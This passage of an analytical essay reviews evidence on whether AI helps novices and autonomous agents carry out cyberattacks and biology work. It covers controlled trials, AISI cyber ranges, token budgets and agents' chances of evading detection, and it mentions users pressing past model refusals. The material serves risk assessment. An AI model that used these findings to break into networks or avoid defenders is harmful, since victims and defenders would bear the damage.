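War is the closest thing to a test of how fast destructive operations can go, because both sides have reasons to hurry. In Lawfare, Maschmeyer reviewed the first two years of the full-scale war in Ukraine and found four major operations that seemed to achieve intense, controlled effects with relatively little preparation, contrary to his theory. But some of them had used inside access that one side gained by conquering territory. Attackers who could enter the building had much less need for the months that outsiders normally spend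 getting into a system and learning its layout.

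## Whether people with AI complete the whole chain: controlled trials

Histories of past attacks leave out most of the people who tried and failed, and nobody can rerun an attack to find out what AI would have changed. A randomised controlled trial avoids both problems. Researchers give AI to some participants at random, set everyone the same tasks and compare how many in each group finish. In 2026 two teams published such trials, one in computer hacking and one in a biology laboratory, with tasks that resembled parts of an attack. Neither trial found convincing evidence that AI helped more people to finish. But both used AI models from 2025, and newer models have since solved each of the hacking challenges in under an hour.

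### Why uplift needs a control group

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to an AI model and score. The score cannot measure uplift, because it involves no comparison with people working without AI. Suppose a model correctly answers 90 per cent of the questions a beginner would need to ask. The uplift may still be close to zero if the beginner could have found the same answers on YouTube, asks the wrong questions, or can't put the answers into practice.

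Models have also become too good at the benchmarks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks no longer provide useful information about what models can do, although some of the harder ones still do. When models did worse than experts, developers could cite the low scores as evidence that the risk was small. High scores are harder to interpret, and a co-author of the laboratory trial argues in a METR essay that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk.

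Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't is not enough either. In a 72-hour hacking contest called NeuroGrid, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73 per cent of the AI teams completed at least one challenge, against 46 per cent of the others. But the teams chose whether to use AI, and people who can connect an agent to a contest platform may well be better with computers than the average entrant. Nobody can tell how much of the 27-point gap this explains.

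Accounts of the contest also differ on who gained most from AI. Help Net Security reports that AI's advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports larger productivity gains for experienced teams. Both could be right, since they use different measures. A team's rank also depends partly on its use of AI, so comparisons within a rank are hard to interpret.

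Random assignment removes most of this problem. If the groups are large enough, they will be alike on average in skill, motivation and every other trait, including those nobody measured. A difference in completion must then come from AI or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how likely chance alone is to produce a difference that large.

### RAND's cyber trial

AISI commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps people below expert level carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half had AI tools, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Everyone attempted challenges that formed three attack chains, one easier than the others.

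Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Most of the estimated effects on completing whole chains were not statistically significant, so differences of that size could easily have arisen by chance.

An 18-point gain may not be statistically significant, even though it sounds large. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40 novices have AI and 40 do not, and that 48 per cent of those with AI finish, compared with 30 per cent of those without. The 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 39. That result would be compatible with AI having no effect and with AI more than doubling the number of novices who finish.

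Aguirre and colleagues think novices may have gained more because AI helps the least skilled most, a levelling effect that other studies have found. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve because the chain was easy.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These differences weren't statistically significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished, and they may differ between the groups despite random assignment. If AI enabled some weaker novices to finish slowly, they would lower the AI group's average speed, and the comparison would understate how much time AI saved everyone else.

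Where in the chain AI helps may matter more than how much it helps. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, without adding much at every later step. If this also happens outside the laboratory, AI will increase the number of people who begin an attack more than the number who complete one. That is somewhat reassuring while the later stages stay hard, but it would be much less so if another tool made those stages easy, because more people would already have reached them.

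*Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller study, found a similar pattern. ("Script kiddie" is hackers' slang for someone who attacks computers with programs that other people wrote.) In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, and those with code from an AI model got nearly one step further on average. The researchers chose tasks within a novice's reach, so AI had more chance to make a visible difference than on RAND's harder chains.

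Safeguards also hindered some of RAND's participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 per cent of those refused needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of the models and their safeguards. An attacker using a model without safeguards would have lost less time, though nobody knows whether that would have changed the completion rates.

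### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The Active Site trial is the largest published test of whether AI helps people with hands-on biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. Critics have faulted the trial for testing beginners. The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Of the 153, 77 could use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

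Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but no instructions and nobody to ask. They could try each task as often as they liked. Three core tasks together represented much of the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was harmless. The scientists who judged the results did not know which participants had used AI. The team had also registered its main measure in advance, so it could not switch to one with better results later.

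| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only five people without AI and four with it completed all three tasks. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

Multiplying the success rates for the three tasks gives 1.2 per cent without AI and 2 per cent with it, well below the rates at which people actually completed all three. This is partly because nobody could attempt virus production before succeeding at cell culture. People who did well at one task probably also tended to do well at the others, as in the earlier example of attackers with mixed skills.

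Cell culture was the only individual task on which AI came close to making a significant difference (P = 0.059). Participants with AI also succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 per cent succeeded with AI and 62.5 per cent without, a significant difference. This result deserves less weight than the main one because AI may have influenced who kept attending.

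Hong and colleagues then divided four of the trial's five tasks into 22 smaller steps. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people must pass the early steps to reach the late ones, so an early lead tends to carry through. In a statistical model that allowed for this ordering, the probability that AI helped people to progress was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task. Another model, which pooled the tasks, estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues built the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is more useful for deciding what to test next than for judging the size of the effect.

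Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn some laboratory skills more easily by watching than by reading, which fits the argument that tacit knowledge is hard to put into words. But cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for that reason, was the easiest of the three tasks, and more than half of the novices managed it without AI or a teacher.

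Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had earlier run a pilot with about ten of its own employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. They attempted a basic genetic engineering exercise using either an AI model or only the internet. The results slightly favoured AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and wrong answers from the model slowed some people down. A significant result was unlikely in a study this small. With five people in each group, even five successes against two would not be significant.

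### Knowing and doing

Novices gained far more from AI when the whole task was on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and two universities, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology problems. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without AI.

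After statistical adjustment, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times. The study's headline figure of 4.16 is higher because it is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI did better than novices without it on seven of the eight sets, and better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison is weaker evidence about expertise than it appears.

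On the eighth set, a long virology problem, novices scored 58 per cent without AI and 53 per cent with it, which is not a meaningful difference. The researchers had given both groups the published paper on which the problem was based. They suspect that this removed AI's advantage, because people only had to interpret the literature, not find it. Refusals by the models and a mistake in the instructions may also have lowered the scores. If the researchers are right about the effect of supplying the paper, much of the uplift on the other sets came from finding information, which is also the kind of help that stops being useful soonest in a laboratory.

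AI models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one set of questions, the models averaged 61 per cent and the novices with AI averaged 42 per cent. Zhang, Knight and colleagues think the novices used poor strategies and sometimes trusted the models too little. Access to a capable model therefore doesn't ensure that a novice can use it well, even when the task requires no physical skill.

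A later study casts doubt on whether a lack of practical skill stopped the novices in the laboratory, even if AI supplies knowledge but not skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to reconstruct what the Active Site participants had done, using their conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at the cloning task, which began with planning decisions that participants could make entirely at a computer.

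Of the 60 AI users who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 had a plan that could have worked, according to their notebooks. Twelve of those 29 completed the task, a rate of 41 per cent. The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which put the rate at 21 per cent and made it look as if most people had failed at the practical work. But many of them had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones.

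If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, a good part of what looked like a lack of practical skill was a failure of planning, and the conversations show that the models had often given incorrect advice.

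Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and that the newer models cope better with badly worded questions. Developers can therefore remove wrong advice as an obstacle by releasing better models, which they do every few months, but people still need practice to gain practical skill. The reanalysis tested the newer models on old problems and did not put novices in a laboratory again, so it gives a reason to expect more uplift but does not estimate how much.

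Other recent evidence suggests that AI still helps less with laboratory work than with reading and writing. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Their difficulty may differ from a novice's, because researchers already have the basic skills and may just be waiting for an experiment to finish.

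AI agents are also weak at scientific judgement. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five agents the records of 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint was enough to show they had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist could often give such a hint but a novice usually could not, which supports the view that experts benefit from AI first.

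The criteria were based on each laboratory's decisions, and sometimes another choice may have been just as good. Research also requires more such judgement than repeating a method someone else has worked out. A low score on *LabBench* is therefore better evidence about AI's ability to make discoveries than about its ability to guide a beginner through known steps.

### How much a null result rules out

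Before the laboratory results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the group included virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The table gives the median forecast for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks, and the rates Active Site assumed when it decided how many people to recruit.

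| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly everyone had expected more novices to succeed, and the virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. Four of 77 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true completion rate of about 1 to 13 per cent, so the forecast of 27 per cent was clearly too high for novices with those models and eight weeks.

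The trial is much weaker evidence about how far AI improves a novice's chances. The median forecasts imply that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25. The trial's confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a doubling and a large reduction both remain possible. With only nine successes, the trial doesn't prove that AI gave no uplift.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance was 73 per cent. They would have needed at least 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

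RAND's harder attack chains had the same problem more severely. When nearly everyone fails in both groups, a model that gives no help looks the same as one that helps with every step but the last. Both teams addressed this by measuring partial progress, but people are afraid of completed attacks. A novice who gets through nine of ten steps with AI, instead of four without it, still can't carry out the attack. Whether the next model will get that novice through the tenth step depends on why the step is hard.

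Very rare successes are even harder to study. Suppose AI raised the share of novices who could complete a dangerous project from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. This tenfold increase could matter a great deal if many people tried, but a trial would need more than 10,000 people in each group to detect it reliably. No trial of practical size can rule out such an effect, so researchers have to infer it from easier tasks, on which more people succeed.

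Conditions in the laboratory trial were easier than those of a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, tested the steps as separate tasks and simplified some of them, and participants did not have to hide from the police. A real group would find all of this harder. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions, whereas a real group could work for longer, divide the work among its members and learn to use AI better. Four in ten of the AI users never showed a model a photograph of their work, although that might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong.

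RAND's participants had even less time, up to eight hours for the harder challenges, while a determined criminal could spend weeks. More time would not necessarily increase the uplift, because it would help both groups, but it would raise their scores from near the bottom of the scale and make any uplift easier to see.

The forecasters seem to have given the laboratory result about the right weight. Parry and colleagues had also asked them how likely it was that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. If a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median forecaster would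 put the risk at 0.7 per cent.

The forecasters did not expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7 per cent of novices with AI would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. Those forecasts may be too low if wrong advice was as large an obstacle as Rodriguez, Mak and Admans suggest. But the forecasters had greatly overestimated how much AI would help in the first trial, and they may be right to be cautious now.

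### The cyber challenges again, with newer models

RAND published its report on the cyber trial on 28 May 2026, and the result was out of date almost immediately. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of the same challenges on Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic that can run commands itself. Using models that anyone could buy access to in April 2026, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers gave it simple requests that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

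This was not a trial, since it had no novices and no control group. The lack of a control group matters less than usual, though, because in the earlier trial almost everyone without an agent failed the harder challenges, even with a chatbot. The improvement, from almost nobody succeeding in eight hours to every challenge being solved in under an hour, is too large to be explained by chance or differences between participants.

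A more important limitation is that the study didn't test novices. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same, and they may well be right, but they knew that the challenges had solutions and could recognise when the agent had stalled. A novice might give up or misread a failure. One model also built on progress that a different model had made on the same target, which saved it time and money. The targets also had no defenders to notice the attack or respond to it.

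Even with those reservations, the follow-up makes RAND's null result much less reassuring. People in the trial had to do the work between one answer and the next themselves, whereas an agent does it for them. Aguirre and colleagues described an onboarding uplift, in which novices got started and then stalled. That pattern may have been a feature of chatbots rather than a lasting limit on what novices can do with AI.

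Nobody can run the same quick check in biology, because a software agent cannot handle the samples. Even with an ideal adviser, a novice would still have to do the practical work, and in the cloning task more than half of the people with a workable plan did not finish. The laboratory result should therefore remain valid for longer than the cyber result. How much longer depends partly on how many of the other failures also began with bad advice, because newer models can correct that advice even if their users are no more skilful.

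Trials will probably keep lagging behind the models. METR's essay notes that developers released four frontier models while the laboratory trial was running, and that setting up the trial took four people more than a year. Developers usually release a model a few days or weeks after finishing it. The essay proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers apply to each model. Money is a smaller obstacle than people assume. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million the essay gives for one leading biology benchmark, and most of that cost would stay the same if the researchers tested another model with the same participants.

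### Experts and developers' own tests

The trials described so far mostly tested beginners. Developers have also run controlled tests with experts, but only written ones. In a test that OpenAI published in 2024, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating biological threats. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. In Anthropic's 2026 planning test for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet. The difference was significant, but none of their plans was fully workable.

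These results are consistent with the claim that experts gain from AI, and the later model seems to have helped more. But a written plan tests what people know, and the contrast between the computer-based study and the laboratory trial shows that such a gain may not carry over to completed laboratory work. Experts should lose less of the gain than novices when they move from the plan to the laboratory, but measuring how much less would require a laboratory trial.

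OpenAI has published a smaller human test of its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use the model with its safeguards off and see whether it would give them dangerous ideas in response to simple, open-ended requests. The experts judged that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This is mildly reassuring about the earliest stage of a novel attack, but it has little bearing on whether the model could help someone carry out known steps. The test also cannot measure uplift, because it had only two participants and no control group.

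OpenAI also published a test in which the model ran several weeks of simulated laboratory work, and recovered from mistakes, without human guidance. Turner quotes the company as saying it has not yet decided what result would be worrying. A simulation can show whether a model plans sensibly and notices errors, but it leaves out the difficulties its designers did not think to simulate, and tacit knowledge is largely knowledge of such difficulties.

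No laboratory trial with models from 2026 seems to have appeared yet. According to METR's essay, trials of expert teams will probably be much harder to run, partly because success is hard to define when the work is new, and partly because the research itself could produce dangerous knowledge. The essay suggests starting pilots now. It also advises developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop.

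## Whether AI agents complete attack chains alone: cyber range tests

The agent that solved RAND's hacking challenges in under an hour had a researcher to step in when it stalled. In its cyber ranges, by contrast, AISI gives an agent a goal and access to a simulated network, then leaves it alone until it succeeds or reaches a limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. In April 2026 a model finished one of these ranges for the first time, and by December two models had solved the hardest one in every completed run. There is now little doubt that AI can carry out a long attack unaided, but almost nobody has tested whether it could do so against active defenders.

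### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, with 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The agent starts inside the network, and the designers have left weaknesses along a route for it to find. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of ten runs. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

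The three finished runs account for 96 of the about 220 steps completed across all ten runs, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps each. The failures came later than they would have if every step were equally hard, in which case a model that finished 30 per cent of its runs would complete only about 12 steps in the others. The later steps may have been harder, or the model may have run out of tokens, since AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens and found that results were still improving at that limit.

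OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which also finished Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial site. The table also includes the later Zero Energy results. Its last column gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate, assuming the runs are independent.

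| Range | Model | Runs solved | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, May result | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 72–100% |
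| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded six times and the older version three, but with so few runs the difference could be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, is better evidence of improvement. The gain came from an update to an existing model, so anyone who tracked only new model releases would have missed it.

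The first version of Mythos Preview had failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure was no evidence that agents cannot handle industrial systems. The later success is only weak evidence that agents could shorten a real operation against a power grid or a chemical plant, because experts had arranged the weaknesses in Cooling Tower into a chain and nobody was watching. Sandworm, by contrast, had to learn how particular control centres worked while staying hidden.

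Neither range had defenders or defensive software, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. An agent could therefore try one thing after another, however conspicuous, using up only tokens. Many of those retries would cause trouble for a real intruder.

### How quickly agents improved

AISI also tests separate skills with a set of shorter tasks. It timed human experts on just over a third of them and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates a time horizon from a model's results, which is the length of task, measured by how long experts take, that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

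In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, a rate that would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 AISI had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend. METR's data on software tasks implied a doubling time of 4.2 months, close to AISI's February estimate.

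The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5 months whichever single model is left out. It depends more on the tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell how long a task would have to be before the model became unreliable.

A short doubling time for separate tasks also isn't a measure of how often agents finish whole chains. Digital Watch reports that GPT-5.4 passed 52.4 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent. Yet GPT-5.4 had never finished The Last Ones. Progress on whole attacks can therefore look slow for a long time and then speed up suddenly, as expected when the success rates of 32 steps multiply.

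### Zero Energy

The usual objection to these results was that the networks were easy targets. AISI spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Experts reviewed the security design, and nobody planted a way in. The aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a path through such a network on their own, according to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

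AISI told the agents to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave them no further guidance. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

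Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this in its earlier ranges. This weakens the idea that agents can only follow routes that resemble their training material. AISI took the results as support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models.

Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Its failure therefore suggests that better security stopped a model that was very good at attacking a poorly secured network. But OpenAI released Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra at the start of September, so the extra security held for about two months of progress. Even that may be an overestimate, since Thesis9 reports AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

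Zero Energy was still easier than a well-defended company in several ways:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- No security team or AI system investigated alerts or responded to them.
- A configuration error let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world, although they still had no passwords.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
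- One of the usual Windows protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
- The goal was narrow. An agent did not have to steal anything, cause damage or keep its access.

Because of the configuration error, Zero Energy mostly tested what an agent can do after it has a foothold. This matters little for ordinary crime, since one criminal group often hands a foothold to another within seconds, but it matters more for an attack on a specific, well-protected organisation. In the next version, AISI plans to test gaining a foothold separately from what follows, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

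The test was harder than reality in some ways. The agents had no internet access or human guidance, and the network had no cloud services or old, forgotten systems, which would have offered more ways in. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" for that reason, and because better software around the models or a larger budget might improve them. That description fits the models' skill, but they could still succeed less often against a real company than in the test if the company had people watching its network.

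### Irregular's tests on real products

A simulated network contains only what its designers put there. For one set of 226 challenges, Irregular used real software and hardware and didn't plant any flaws. Some of the challenges required the model to find a flaw that nobody had reported. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
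| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The failure at the Elite level is the best evidence that some targets were still too hard for GPT-6 Astra. But Irregular assigned the levels by expected difficulty, and its predictions were not very accurate. Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The Elite level may still separate the hardest targets from the rest, but the next model might solve an Elite challenge before it masters the other levels.

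One of the flaws that GPT-6 Astra found let it run its own code inside a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which confines harmful code. Against an ordinary installation, an attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. In OpenAI's own trials, the same model combined flaws to attack a hardened browser, with experts leading the work. The sandbox is therefore an obstacle that the model can sometimes get past, at least with expert direction.

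Irregular's multi-stage scenarios are closer to AISI's ranges. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. The number of scenarios solved at least once would matter more than the average success rate to an attacker who could start again after each failure, but not to one who had a single chance.

### What a larger budget buys

Several of AISI's experiments suggest that whether an agent completes an attack in a test depends on how many tokens the tester allows. This matters because the claim that agents cannot complete an attack often comes from a failed test. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model the institute tested could finish the range The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test stopped at 10 million would have suggested that none of them could finish it at all.

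Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task also lengthened the best models' time horizon from about two hours to about 14. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend for models from the past year was about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget. That shortens the doubling time by more than a third. The 4.7-month figure therefore partly reflects the small budget AISI chose so that it could compare old and new models.

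In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with Irregular, each doubling of the tokens added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain took more tokens than the last. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with two million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. If the pattern continued, that model would need about 2.4 billion tokens, 48 times as many, to reach 60 per cent. Three separate tries with 50 million tokens each would give a 66 per cent chance of at least one success, provided the tries were independent. Starting again can therefore be far cheaper than continuing the same attempt if failure costs only money.

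Irregular's preferred measure, cost per success, accounts for this by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. An agent that costs $85 a run and succeeds three times in ten costs about $283 per success. Cost per success usually falls at first as the budget grows, because more runs succeed. It rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs where the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it cannot solve.

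Long attacks need not be prohibitively expensive either. AISI and METR data on 289 tasks suggest that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time an expert would take, or somewhat more slowly, from millions for an hour's work to billions for a week's. At the per-token price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which used 73.1 million tokens, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300, which a criminal group could easily afford. But AISI based the relationship on the cheapest successful run for each task, so it leaves out the cost of failed runs. If longer chains also fail more often, the true cost rises faster with length than this relationship suggests.

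Cheaper models let an attacker retry more often, but retries can't make up for missing ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a full run on The Last Ones at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. An attacker could have run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek's model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was well behind the best model. If it couldn't complete some step, all 71 runs would have failed there.

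GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in that comparison, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether a particular step was too hard or the model was losing track of a long task. The cause affects how long the limit will last, because better software around the model might help it keep track, while a missing skill would probably require a better model.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, found that performance eventually levelled off with more computing power for models from every period it examined. However, the largest useful computing budget grew over time, so an estimate of performance based on last year's model and budget will usually be too low.

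AISI found that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, and help little when feedback is missing or slow. Much of hacking gives clear feedback, because the agent can see whether an attempt to enter a system has worked. But an agent can't easily tell whether it has stayed hidden, since it may not learn that a defender has noticed it until the defender acts. Extra tokens may therefore help less with stealth than with breaking in.

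### The friction nobody has tested

The number of steps in an attack no longer seems to give much protection to a network that no one is actively defending. In all 23 completed runs, the Astra models got through a network that experts had tried to secure, without a person to connect the stages. The median cost was a few hundred dollars at most. A shortage of skilled labour is also a weaker limit than it was, at least for anyone who can get a model of this quality without its safeguards.

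It is much less certain whether such an agent could stay hidden. Its speed would be a large advantage. The typical intruder goes unnoticed for 14 days, according to Mandiant's median for 2025. In a network with that median, an agent that needed only 15.4 hours would escape detection 97 per cent of the time, if it were no more conspicuous per hour than the typical intruder. If it were 20 times as likely to be noticed in any given hour, the figure would fall to 53 per cent. AISI's ranges did not penalise noise, so the agents had no reason to be quiet, and nobody has published a figure for how conspicuous they were.

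Irregular's evasion challenges come closest to measuring whether agents can avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent, barely higher than Sol. If an attack required the agent to evade detection at three separate points, with a 52 per cent chance each time, it would get through all three 14 per cent of the time. Real attacks may not work like that, and two models from the same company are too few to establish that progress has stopped. Still, an agent that breaks in reliably but hides only half the time is more dangerous to an organisation that ignores its alerts than to one that acts on them.

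Human defenders would also make retries harder. After a failed attempt, they might close the route, replace passwords or disconnect machines. In the invented 32-step example, the attacker's chance of finishing fell from 92 to 43 per cent when half of all failures ended the attack. AISI has said since April that it intends to add active defenders to its ranges. Testing the same agent on the same network with and without a security team would settle more of this dispute than another undefended range, however difficult.

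Ranges can't easily measure some other kinds of friction. The tests gave every agent a target and ended when it reached a technical goal. A real attacker has to choose a victim whose failure would hurt many people, and control of a simulated research network doesn't show how often an agent would find one like Change Healthcare, on which so many others depended. AISI also did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, who might supply the judgement that an agent lacks.

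## What AI-assisted intrusions have shown so far

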